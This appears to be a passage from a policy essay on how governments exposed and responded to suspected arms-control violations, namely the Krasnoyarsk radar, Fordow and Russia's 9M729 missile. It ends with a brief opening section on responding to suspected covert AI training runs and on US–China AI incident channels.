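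Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, explain the choice of site in their book *The Big Five*, which Michael Krepon summarizes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). To watch the northeastern approaches legally, the Soviet Union would have had to build the radar somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was brutal and no infrastructure existed to support construction. Krasnoyarsk was much cheaper. After a long internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, with space tracking as a partly true cover story.

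Former officials have an interest in saying that a violation was meant to save money, but CIA director William Webster gave Reagan much the same explanation in 1988. He said that the Soviets needed to fill a gap and that the land further out was "all wasteland." If this is right, the American charge of a violation was correct and the breach was deliberate, but Moscow was trying to save money. The plan for a nationwide defense that many officials inferred from the violation probably did not exist.

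### Three years of denial

Cloud and the long Arctic night hid the site from satellites, so the United States did not find it until July 1983, an estimated two to two and a half years after construction began. Ellis asked the Soviets to stop work while the two sides discussed the radar. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless."

The private complaint had little chance to work, because the radar was in the news within weeks. By 5 August the Heritage Foundation had published the radar's dimensions and the legal case against it. In January 1984 the administration officially told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, pressure from conservative senators who wanted more led the White House to release a summary of an advisory committee's report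 that accused Moscow of "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined.

The first official charges did not convince everyone. The Federation of American Scientists said the complaint concerned "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose." In March 1986 a British minister told Parliament only that the radar's position and direction raised "serious questions" (Hansard, 1986). But opinion in the United States moved steadily toward the administration's view. Krepon recalls that Paul Warnke, a leading supporter of arms control, testified to Congress that the radar was a violation, and that Robert McNamara, George Kennan and other critics of Reagan's policies rejected the Soviet explanation in print. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call the radar a clear violation, and Reagan cited the vote in his report to Congress that December (Reagan Library,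 1987).

These critics had no reason to take Reagan's word for it, but anyone could check the radar charge by comparing a map with the text of Article VI. In late 1986 a French satellite also photographed the buildings. The yellow rain charge, by contrast, had depended on laboratory results that others could not repeat.

None of this stopped the work. The radar looked complete from the outside in 1986, according to Reagan's March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987). The United States also imposed no direct penalty. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times quoted Adelman, the arms control agency's director, as saying that American security "has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance," and the Pentagon had not asked for money to offset the violations.

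Soviet officials, however, acknowledged the breach among themselves almost three years before they did so in public. In a note dated 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations.

### Moscow opens the site

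In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spend four hours at the radar with staff members and two scientists. They were the first Westerners to visit it. The group took about 1,000 photographs. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that they found shoddy construction at least two years from completion. They saw none of the reinforcement against a nuclear blast that a radar would need to direct a battle.

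The visitors concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time," because it was not yet working and the Soviets had therefore not "deployed" it. This argument was weak. As the Los Angeles Times commentary *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* pointed out, the treaty counted facilities under construction, and a rule meant to give years of warning would be useless if it applied only once a radar was switched on. The State Department suggested that the tour might be propaganda. Yet the visitors had collected real evidence that the radar was not designed for battle management, and by admitting them Moscow had signaled that it wanted to settle the matter.

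In October the Soviets stopped construction for a year. The following month, as Gorbachev prepared for a summit with Reagan, six senior officials advised the leadership on what to offer. In *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) first proposed trading the radar against two American ones, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Article VI allowed such radars only on the edge of a party's own territory, and these were abroad. Washington answered that it was only modernizing radars that predated the treaty. The commentary in the Los Angeles Times described Krasnoyarsk as undoubtedly illegal and Thule as almost surely illegal.

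The six officials would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk as a last resort, if neither side left the ABM Treaty for ten years. They dismissed all the "other" American accusations about missile defense as biased and untrue, but did not say the same of the accusation about Krasnoyarsk.

### The argument over "material breach"

The two governments had to review the ABM Treaty every five years. Washington delayed the review planned for 1987 by almost a year, hoping that Moscow would dismantle the radar first. Meanwhile, American officials argued over whether to call the radar a material breach. National security adviser Colin Powell explained the legal question to Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. A material breach is a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose, and it entitles the other party to suspend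 or end the treaty. Because Reagan had already declared a violation, the United States could make any response the treaty permitted. It needed to declare a material breach only if it wanted to suspend the treaty, which no agency had proposed.

Reagan's advisers therefore disagreed about whether to claim a right that almost none of them wanted to use. They argued the question in front of him on 6 July 1988, as recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci thought that if Reagan did not make the declaration, no future president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese argued that halting construction changed nothing, since a burglar who climbs back out of the window has still committed a crime. William Burns, Adelman's successor at the arms control agency, was to lead the American delegation at the review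 and wanted the threat of a declaration as leverage.

The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring the radar a material breach. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, said that the "magic words" would signal an intention to leave the treaty and alarm allies and most of Congress. Paul Nitze warned that the Soviets could use the dispute procedures of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to tie the United States up for years. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar was transmitting. He also feared that if the Soviets did dismantle it, they would press the United States to dismantle the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. Even Ellis, who had made the first complaint, advised against the declaration.

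Herres was right that an unfinished radar could not yet direct a battle, but the rule also protected warning time. The Soviets had been building for more than five years, and the CIA thought they needed three or four more to repair and finish the radar. If the United States had seen the first digging, it would have had at least eight years' warning, but by 1988 only three or four remained.

In *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, White House staff asked whether Reagan could explain why he was making the declaration now and what he would do next. Nothing had changed at the site since construction stopped, and earlier attempts to get the agencies to agree on responses had mostly failed. The staff expected that officials would have to list what the United States would *not* do, which would make the declaration look empty. Five years after detecting the radar,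 the government was still working out how to respond, which Iklé had told it to decide beforehand.

In August Reagan decided against declaring a material breach before or during the review, and ordered the Pentagon to work out possible responses. In a statement of 8 August (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House warned that the United States would "have to consider" declaring a breach if the radar remained. This was a sensible compromise as long as Moscow did not know how few responses were available. But within days of the July meeting someone had leaked the agencies' disagreement, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a three-to-two vote in favor of declaring a breach.

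### Officials who wanted to leave the treaty

A few officials wanted more than the radar's removal. In 1983 Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on missile defenses, some of them based in space. SDI was meant to lead to a nationwide defense, which the ABM Treaty banned. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, sent the president a memorandum, which Powell attached to his own. Graham's memorandum called the aims of the treaty and SDI "fundamentally inconsistent." He wanted to "chart a transition out of the ABM Treaty," and he told the July meeting that the United States could do better research without it. Meese suggested deploying SDI as the response to the radar.

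The charge was useful in other arguments too. From 1985 the administration promoted a "broad" reading of the treaty, under which it could test new kinds of defenses. The Senate eventually defeated this reading (Podvig, 2000, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*). In a speech reproduced in *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*, one senator argued that the radar showed "how irrelevant" the debate over America's own compliance was. The administration had also often cited Krasnoyarsk as a reason for abandoning the limits of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. Before the election, Vice President Bush's staff reported that some officials expected a fight at the Republican convention unless the administration made its charges sound more serious. Their memorandum is included in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note* on June 1988.

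The radar was illegal whatever the accusers wanted, so the accusation was not a pretext. Secretary of State Shultz, who wanted to keep the treaty, pressed Moscow about the radar as firmly as anyone. He told Reagan that the Soviets were better placed than the United States to benefit from a quick end to the limits on defenses. But the mixed motives on the American side left the accusation open to attack. Webster predicted that the Soviets would call a declaration of material breach a way to escape the treaty and win support for SDI, and Graham's memorandum would have given them strong evidence.

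### From partial offers to an admission

From 1987 the Soviets made a series of offers, nearly all of which would have let them keep something:

| When | What Moscow offered | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer 1987 | Less electric power for the radar, and periodic inspections | To keep it for tracking satellites |
| October 1987 | A halt to construction | A similar halt at Fylingdales, which it did not get |
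| July 1988 | Verified dismantling | Nine or ten more years of the ABM Treaty |
| August 1988 | Joint operation with the United States | To keep it for tracking objects in deep space |
| September 1988 | Removal of the transmitting antenna | To keep the receiver for research |

Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control official, announced the July offer to reporters less than two weeks after Reagan's advisers met. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* attributed the timing to the reported recommendation to declare a material breach. That may explain the timing, but Zaikov and colleagues had prepared the same exchange as their fallback eight months earlier.

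At the treaty review in Geneva that August, Karpov was much franker in private than in public. Over lunch with Burns, he acknowledged that the radar was in the wrong place and said that Moscow might have to destroy it. He later asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviets acted. By 30 August he was saying that he had no instructions to agree to destroy the radar and that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed doing so, according to another editorial note in Foreign Relations of the United States. The review ended the next day without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the American statement declared new strategic arms agreements impossible while the radar stood.

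In New York in September, Karpov told Burns the reasons for the resistance, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum for the Record* (1988). He said that the decision to build went back to Brezhnev, and that the present leaders wanted to recover as much as they could of the "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" spent. Burns replied that under any partial solution, restoring the radar should take at least as long as building one at Krasnoyarsk from scratch.

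The Soviet proposals failed this test by the Soviets' own figures. *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1988) describes a meeting of experts on 31 October at which a Soviet specialist named Sidorov listed six features that he said made the radar unsuitable for early warning. He said, for instance, that it lacked the computers to process large amounts of data in real time and had no protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Sidorov thought that adding what it lacked would take at least three years, much less than building it had taken. Several of his points would also have been true of an unfinished early-warning radar. The United States insisted that the Soviets destroy both buildings, including the foundations.

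The radar was still standing when Reagan left office. On 18 January 1989, two days before his term ended, he wrote in his diary, "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach'" (quoted in Foreign Relations of the United States). That September, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and cost and would dismantle the radar. Krepon mentions no condition attached to the promise this time. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was as big as the Egyptian pyramids and was an "open violation" of the treaty.

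Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. But Katayev had conceded the breach in 1986, and Shevardnadze had signed the proposals of November 1987. The leadership took so long because it had to overcome the objections and give up hope of a trade. Dismantling followed, and in October 1990 a Soviet newspaper lamented the radar's "sad fate" under a headline about hitting a secret installation with a sledgehammer. By January readers were suggesting other uses for the site, according to FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991).

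### What publicity contributed

The United States could expose this suspected violation with less risk than most. The Soviets knew that American satellites photographed their territory, and the ABM Treaty relied on such monitoring. The radar's buildings were too large to move or bury, so publicity would do little to help the Soviets hide them. The intelligence agencies still kept their detailed analysis secret, and the CIA did not release the report on the antenna angles until 2011. No third state could copy the breach, because the treaty had only two parties. The main danger was that the United States would use the violation as a reason to leave the treaty.

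Publicity alone did not change Soviet behavior, though. Construction continued for more than three years after the official accusation of January 1984. By the time it stopped, Gorbachev had come to power and wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons (START), which Washington refused to sign until the radar was gone. Moscow had also decided that preserving the ABM Treaty was its best means of restraining SDI. The illegal radar damaged that effort because it gave Americans who disliked the treaty their best argument. When the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar in July 1988, they asked for a commitment to the treaty, and at the treaty review in August they asked for a statement of satisfaction with it.

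On this view, SDI helped get the radar removed, but the evidence does not support Graham's claim that Moscow would give way once the United States threatened to leave the treaty. Shultz and the Chiefs kept the treaty in force, so the Soviets could still save it by dismantling the radar. If Reagan had begun to withdraw, Moscow would have had little reason to tear down a radar that might soon be legal.

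Gorbachev's new openness cannot be the whole explanation either, since his government was still denying the germ program in 1990. That program was harder to see from outside and mattered more to the military. But the United States had also attached consequences to the radar and not, as far as the documents show, to the germ program.

Publicity probably did the most good by making that condition believable. Baker or Shultz could have set it in private, but Moscow might have expected them to drop it for the sake of START, just as Washington dropped its conditions for Pakistan. Moscow had some reason to hope so, since Reagan had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 while the radar still stood. Repeated public statements linking START to the radar made the condition harder to drop, and the treaty would also need the approval of a Senate that had voted 93 to 2 for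 dismantling the radar. Publicity made it harder for both governments to back down. It forced the Soviets to admit the violation explicitly and carry out an expensive demolition, whereas after an earlier private complaint they had simply stopped the tracking by the SA-5 radar. But stopping the tracking had cost Moscow almost nothing, and a private complaint probably would not have persuaded it to write off a billion rubles.

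Western governments waited much longer before exposing Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence had followed the site for years. Observers could not tell the purpose of a tunnel from its appearance, as they could with the face of a radar, and the governments wanted firmer evidence and a common position before they spoke. On 21 September 2009 Iran, apparently aware that the site had been discovered, sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a short letter declaring a second enrichment plant. Four days later, in Pittsburgh, President Obama, President Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Brown of Britain jointly accused Iran of building the plant in secret. Iran claimed that it did not have to declare a plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, which the agency disputed. But the letter had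 confirmed that the plant existed, so the three leaders had less need to expose their sources to prove it. Inspectors visited in October. Iran still finished the plant, and by early 2012 it was enriching uranium there.

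## From private complaint to public accusation: the 9M729 missile

The accusation about the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, depended on flight data that only intelligence agencies could collect, whereas the earlier one about the Krasnoyarsk radar could be checked with a map. The United States did not explain in public what Russia had done until late 2018, more than five years after its first private complaint. Russia had deployed the missile by then.

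### Two tests that looked legal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The parties could test those on land, but only from a fixed launcher used solely for tests and distinguishable from an operational one.

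The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains two more rules that mattered here. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, not the distance it covered in a particular test. If a type of missile fell within the banned range, every missile of that type was illegal.

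On 30 November 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had exploited the exception for tests. According to his statement, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a design bureau called Novator began developing the 9M729 in secret, probably in the mid-2000s. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers, as it might have tested a naval missile. It then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers, as it might have tested a legal short-range missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

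Each series had an innocent explanation, and Russia was developing other cruise missiles, which the treaty allowed, at the same site. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat, an online magazine, wrote that this would presumably require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to its engineers during flight. American inspectors could not check on site because inspections under the treaty had ended in May 2001.

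An invented example shows how much that link mattered. Suppose an allied government puts the chance of a secret ground-launched missile at 20 percent. If Russia would have carried out both kinds of test anyway for its legal missiles, knowing that the tests took place leaves the estimate at 20 percent. The ally then sees flight data showing that the missiles in the two series match, which it would expect in 90 percent of illegal programs and 5 percent of legal ones. Of 100 such cases, a match would appear in 18 of the 20 illegal programs and 4 of the 80 legal ones, so the chance of a violation rises to about 82 percent. The whole increase comes from the flight data, which is also the evidence from which Moscow could learn most about how the United States had watched the tests.

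### From a briefing to an accusation

American agencies saw the first tests in 2008, at the Kapustin Yar range in western Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, later told Congress that the United States had not assumed a violation because Russia might have been developing a naval or air-launched missile. Only the later tests, she said, showed that the missile was ground-launched. After that, the circle of people who knew widened slowly:

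| When | Who learned | What was new to them |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Members of Congress | Russian missile tests raised a compliance concern |
| May 2013 | The Russian government | The United States had noticed |
| January 2014 | NATO governments and newspaper readers | The suspect weapon was a ground-launched cruise missile |
| July 2014 | Everyone | The United States had formally found a violation |
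| November 2017 | Everyone | The missile's Russian name and its maker |
| 2018 | NATO governments | Some of the underlying intelligence |
| November 2018 | Everyone | How the two series of tests fitted together |

Gottemoeller's account is consistent with Coats's and explains the delay up to 2011. It explains less well why the administration then waited about 17 months to complain to Moscow and two years to brief NATO. In February 2014 two Republican senators, Kelly Ayotte and Roger Wicker, asked whether the administration had held back information to protect New START, the strategic arms treaty that the Senate had approved in December 2010. If officials reached their conclusion only in late 2011, they had no finding to withhold during the Senate debate, although they may already have suspected a violation. The public edition of the annual compliance report covering 2012 raised no doubts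 about compliance with the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*.

The Obama administration had hoped to settle the matter without a public accusation, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* (2018). But Moscow told Gottemoeller that it had investigated and considered the case closed. American officials briefed a NATO committee in January 2014, and the New York Times reported the suspected violation on 29 January. The next day a State Department spokeswoman confirmed that the United States had raised the "possibility" of a violation and said that officials were still reviewing it. Republican senators were meanwhile holding up Gottemoeller's promotion over the issue.

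In early July a committee of cabinet-level officials agreed unanimously that Russia had committed a "serious violation," according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. At the end of the month the State Department published the finding in its annual report, and Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin to propose talks. The report was overdue, which helps explain the timing. The United States also had less goodwill to protect by then, because Russia had annexed Crimea and was supporting an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine.

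The finding named no missile, gave no test dates and cited no evidence. A day later the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) predicted that this would leave the public guessing and let Russian officials dismiss the charge as unsubstantiated. The article itself wrongly suggested the R-500, a shorter-range missile fired from the Iskander launcher. Gottemoeller ruled out the R-500 that December. Other analysts suspected a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, or a naval missile that Russia had fired from the wrong kind of launcher. Specialists who might have defended the charge were arguing about which weapon it concerned.

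One official description may have made denial easier. Administration officials described the missile as one that Russia had "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges. Most listeners would have pictured a long flight from a mobile launcher. According to Coats's later account, that had not happened, so Russia could deny such a flight without lying.

### What Moscow answered

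The Russian Foreign Ministry responded to the July 2014 finding by saying that "absolutely no proof has been provided." In later meetings, Russian officials denied everything and asked for details. Coats interpreted these requests as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the tests, though an innocent government would also have asked for details. Russia's complaint about the lack of proof grew weaker as the United States shared more information. By 2017, according to the State Department's compliance report, the United States had given Moscow the internal designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. These details were certainly enough for Russia to identify the missile.

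Russia made three charges of its own. It said that the United States tested its missile defenses against target rockets that resembled banned missiles, that American armed drones were ground-launched cruise missiles, and that the Mk-41 launchers planned for missile defense sites in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles. The last charge was the most plausible, because American ships use the Mk-41 to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the treaty treated all launchers of a type alike. At a meeting in September 2014, American officials explained why they considered all three programs legal. Russia kept repeating the charges, which later gave it something to bargain with.

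Either party could summon the treaty's Special Verification Commission to resolve questions of compliance. The United States did not do so over the 9M729 until October 2016, when, according to press reports, it had noticed that Russia was building more missiles than a test program needed. At the commission's meeting in mid-November, both sides listed their complaints but made no progress. Russia deployed the missile the following month. By then the two governments had been arguing about it for three and a half years, partly in confidential meetings of experts.

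An earlier session might not have achieved much more. The Soviet and American commissioners of the 1970s had often disagreed about what a text meant, which they could settle by agreeing on a definition. In this case Russia denied the facts, and the commission could establish them only if Russia answered questions or the United States revealed its evidence. Neither would.

### Naming the missile

The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing the treaty. On 29 November Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly identified the missile as Novator's 9M729. Nine days later, more than four years after the first complaint, the administration finally set out specific consequences for Russia. It would take economic measures against the entities that had helped to develop and make the missile, and begin research on an American ground-launched missile of the same range,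 which the treaty allowed. It would also continue to negotiate, and it promised to drop both measures if Russia complied. Congress authorized $58 million that year for defenses and other military responses.

Once the name was public, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed, then said it was an upgraded Iskander missile of legal range. Russia was still denying a violation, but much more narrowly than before. An American general had already confirmed the missile's deployment in March 2017, but this was the first time both governments were openly discussing the same weapon, and they disagreed about how far it could fly.

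Releasing the missile's name would probably have done the United States little harm. Russia knew what it had built, and Washington had already told it in private which chassis carried the missile and where the tests had taken place. Nothing in the public record suggests that the name would have pointed to a particular informant or intercepted document, though it might have. Releasing it in July 2014 would have spared the specialists the work of identifying the missile and forced Russia to defend a particular weapon two years before it was in service.

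In late November 2018 the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometers. A single flight cannot establish a cruise missile's maximum range, because the missile can be launched with less fuel or land early. Ryabkov's figure also did not cover the earlier flights from a fixed launcher. Four days later, Coats said that Russia had always refused to answer questions about those flights.

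### Persuading the allies

The missile mainly threatened Europe. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites an estimated range of 2,500 kilometers, enough to reach most European capitals from Russia but not the United States mainland. Washington therefore needed European governments to believe the charge, both to pressure Moscow and to avoid blame if the treaty collapsed.

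NATO moved slowly toward the American view. Its members heard of the suspicion in January 2014. At their summit in Brussels in July 2018, four years after the formal American finding, the allies said only that a violation was the most plausible assessment, since Russia had given no credible answer about the missile. During 2018 the United States shared more of its intelligence with them. On 4 December, in NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), their foreign ministers declared that the allies "have concluded" that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty, and supported the American finding of a material breach.

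Two things besides the evidence had changed by the time the allies declared Russia in breach. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, so the threat was no longer hypothetical. And on 20 October President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* reports that allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance and agreed in return to declare the breach, so their declaration was partly a concession to gain more time. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply before the United States would suspend its obligations.

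Coats released his account six weeks after Trump's announcement, four days after Ryabkov had set out Russia's case and four days before the ministers met. The fullest public explanation of the violation thus helped to gather support for leaving the treaty, though an earlier release might have helped to enforce it. Some were also suspicious of Washington's motives. The Diplomat described the withdrawal as more likely the result of the hostility of John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, to arms control agreements in general. Like the officials who had hoped to use the Krasnoyarsk radar to escape the ABM Treaty, Bolton gave Moscow a way to draw attention away from the violation.

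In a last offer in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia said it would display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson said that an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel," and that Russia had to destroy the missiles and launchers. On 23 January Russia held a display anyway for foreign military attachés and reporters, but showed only the missile's canister. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the legal 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away.

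Thompson was right about the display, since observers could learn nothing about the fuel or engine from a closed tube. A proper inspection would have been more useful, because the size of the fuel tank and the weight of the missile help to determine its range. It still could not have cleared the 9M729 if Coats was right, because the treaty banned the whole type once Russia had built it to fly a prohibited distance. But the United States could have asked for such an inspection in front of its allies. Doubters would then have had either measurements or, if Russia refused, a further reason to believe the charge. The United States would have had to open the Romanian site in return, which European governments might have thought a fair exchange.

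On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Would earlier disclosure have worked better?

Critics of the Obama administration's caution can point out that it gained little. For three years Russia denied that the missile existed, outside experts at first identified the wrong one, and NATO made no joint finding. Within about a year after the missile was named, the allies declared a breach. If the administration had fully briefed them and published the name in 2014, they might have done so while Russia was still testing the missile and before an American president announced that he was leaving the treaty anyway.

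Defenders of the delay can argue that the decisive evidence was also the most sensitive. If Russia had learned that the United States could match the missiles in two series of tests, it could have encrypted or reduced its transmissions, or changed how it tested the next weapon. Silence also left Moscow able to return to compliance without admitting a violation. It could have stopped the mobile tests, much as the Soviet Union had stopped tracking missiles with the SA-5 radar, and explained the long flights as tests of a naval missile. A Russian press report of October 2014 gave such an explanation, quoting a Defense Ministry source who said that a missile that flew 2,600 kilometers the year before was a naval one, fired from the ground to save money.

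Even after July 2014, Russia could have canceled the missile quietly, because the public did not know which one was at issue. As far as the Congressional Research Service could tell, Russian officials never offered the naval explanation in their meetings with the Americans. Russia went on to finish the tests and deploy the missile. By early 2015, after four or five rounds of denial, Washington had little reason to keep open the option of a quiet cancellation, since Moscow showed no interest in it.

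The argument for silence to protect sources also weakened over time. Coats said that Russia had completed its flight tests by 2015. Disclosure after that could no longer help Russia hide those tests, although it might have helped Russia hide future programs. His 2018 statement also revealed fairly little about methods, because it described what Russia had done but not how the United States knew. The United States could probably have released a similar account, including the missile's name, in 2015 or 2016 with about the same risk to its sources.

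Earlier publicity alone would not necessarily have united the allies. Some European governments feared a new arms race more than they doubted the evidence, so they had a reason to keep asking for proof. Intelligence officers could have removed that excuse as early as 2014 by showing them the matching flight data in confidence, without revealing the method to the public. It is not known how much of this the January 2014 briefing included, but the later need to share more intelligence suggests that it was not enough.

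### The missile after the treaty

The evidence that Russia deployed the 9M729 comes from more than one source. The New York Times reported the deployment in February 2017, General Paul Selva of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed it to Congress the next month, and NATO adopted the finding in December 2018. Russia acknowledges the missile but has always denied that it broke the treaty.

In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. Western governments largely disbelieved him because they thought Russia had already deployed some. TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment* reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry renounced the promise on 4 August 2025. The ministry cited American plans to station such missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it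 no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). But Russia had already used a new ballistic missile that the treaty would also have banned, the Oreshnik, which it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia was using the 9M729 against his country. A second senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022. Ukraine had a motive to publicize the launches, since it was asking Trump for Tomahawk missiles and Sybiha presented the attacks as disrespect toward Trump, but the physical evidence supports the claim. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) reports that the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis and analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes examined photographs of debris, some of it stamped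 "9M729," and thought it very probably came from that missile. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and Russia's Defense Ministry did not comment.

A Ukrainian law enforcement source told Balmforth that Russia had fired at least four more 9M729s on 17 February 2026. The most recent report is weaker. Soha's *Ukraine sững sờ vì Nga phóng loại tên lửa siêu hiếm*, a Vietnamese news article, repeats a claim by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that footage of debris from an attack on Kyiv on the night of 24 May showed another 9M729.

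One of these attacks bears on the original dispute. Ukrainian prosecutors say that a 9M729 that struck a house in the village of Lapaiivka, near Lviv, on 5 October 2025 had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If they are right, the missile has a range at least two and a half times the maximum that Ryabkov gave in 2018. This does not prove that it had that range while the treaty was in force, because Russia was free to modify it after August 2019. But the evidence fits the American account much better than the Russian one, and it comes from wreckage on the ground rather than from secret intercepts.

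### A weapon already in production

Russia already wanted to be rid of the INF Treaty when the United States first noticed something wrong. In 2007 its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wished to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. Saving the treaty would have required Putin to give up a working missile for an agreement he disliked, whereas Gorbachev had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar, which did not yet work, to save a treaty he valued.

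Russia would have had less to give up if it had been confronted earlier. It had only a test program in late 2011, but by the end of 2016 it had a production line and units armed with the missile. A private warning in early 2012 would have reached Moscow about three years before the flight tests were complete, when officials could have ended the program with far less embarrassment and waste. That was the best time for a complaint to work without a serious penalty behind it, though it would probably still have failed, given Russia's interest in such weapons.

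After production began, a different order of disclosures would probably not have reversed the program by itself. Moscow had by then faced a private complaint, a leak and a formal accusation without changing course. The remaining means of pressure was a military response, for which the treaty's own history offered a precedent. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles in five European countries while offering to negotiate over the Soviet SS-20. The first arrived in 1983, despite protests by millions of people. Four years later Gorbachev agreed in the treaty to destroy all 654 SS-20s, including those already deployed.

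A similar effort against the 9M729 would have needed allies who were convinced early and willing to accept missiles on their territory. It would also have needed an American government that treated the matter as urgent, but Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Senate in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage." Full briefings in 2014 would have given NATO two years to prepare such a response before Russia deployed the missile, but would not have guaranteed one. In June 2019, five weeks before the treaty ended, the alliance's defense ministers said they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Russia could therefore keep the 9M729 without facing the kind of weapon that had once persuaded Moscow to give up the SS-20.

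## Responding to suspected covert AI training

American agencies first saw tests of the 9M729 missile about eight years before Russia deployed it. A covert training run, in which a government or company secretly trains an AI model using more computation than an agreement allows, could be over in a month. Such a breach is still hypothetical, because as of late November 2026 limits on training had been proposed but no governments had agreed on a binding one.

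### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A few laws already refer to the amount of computation used to train a model. European Union law, for instance, places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 operations, but still allows the training. These laws bind companies but don't give any government a right to complain about another's training runs.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that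 neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps by which rivals try to make their conduct more transparent to each other.

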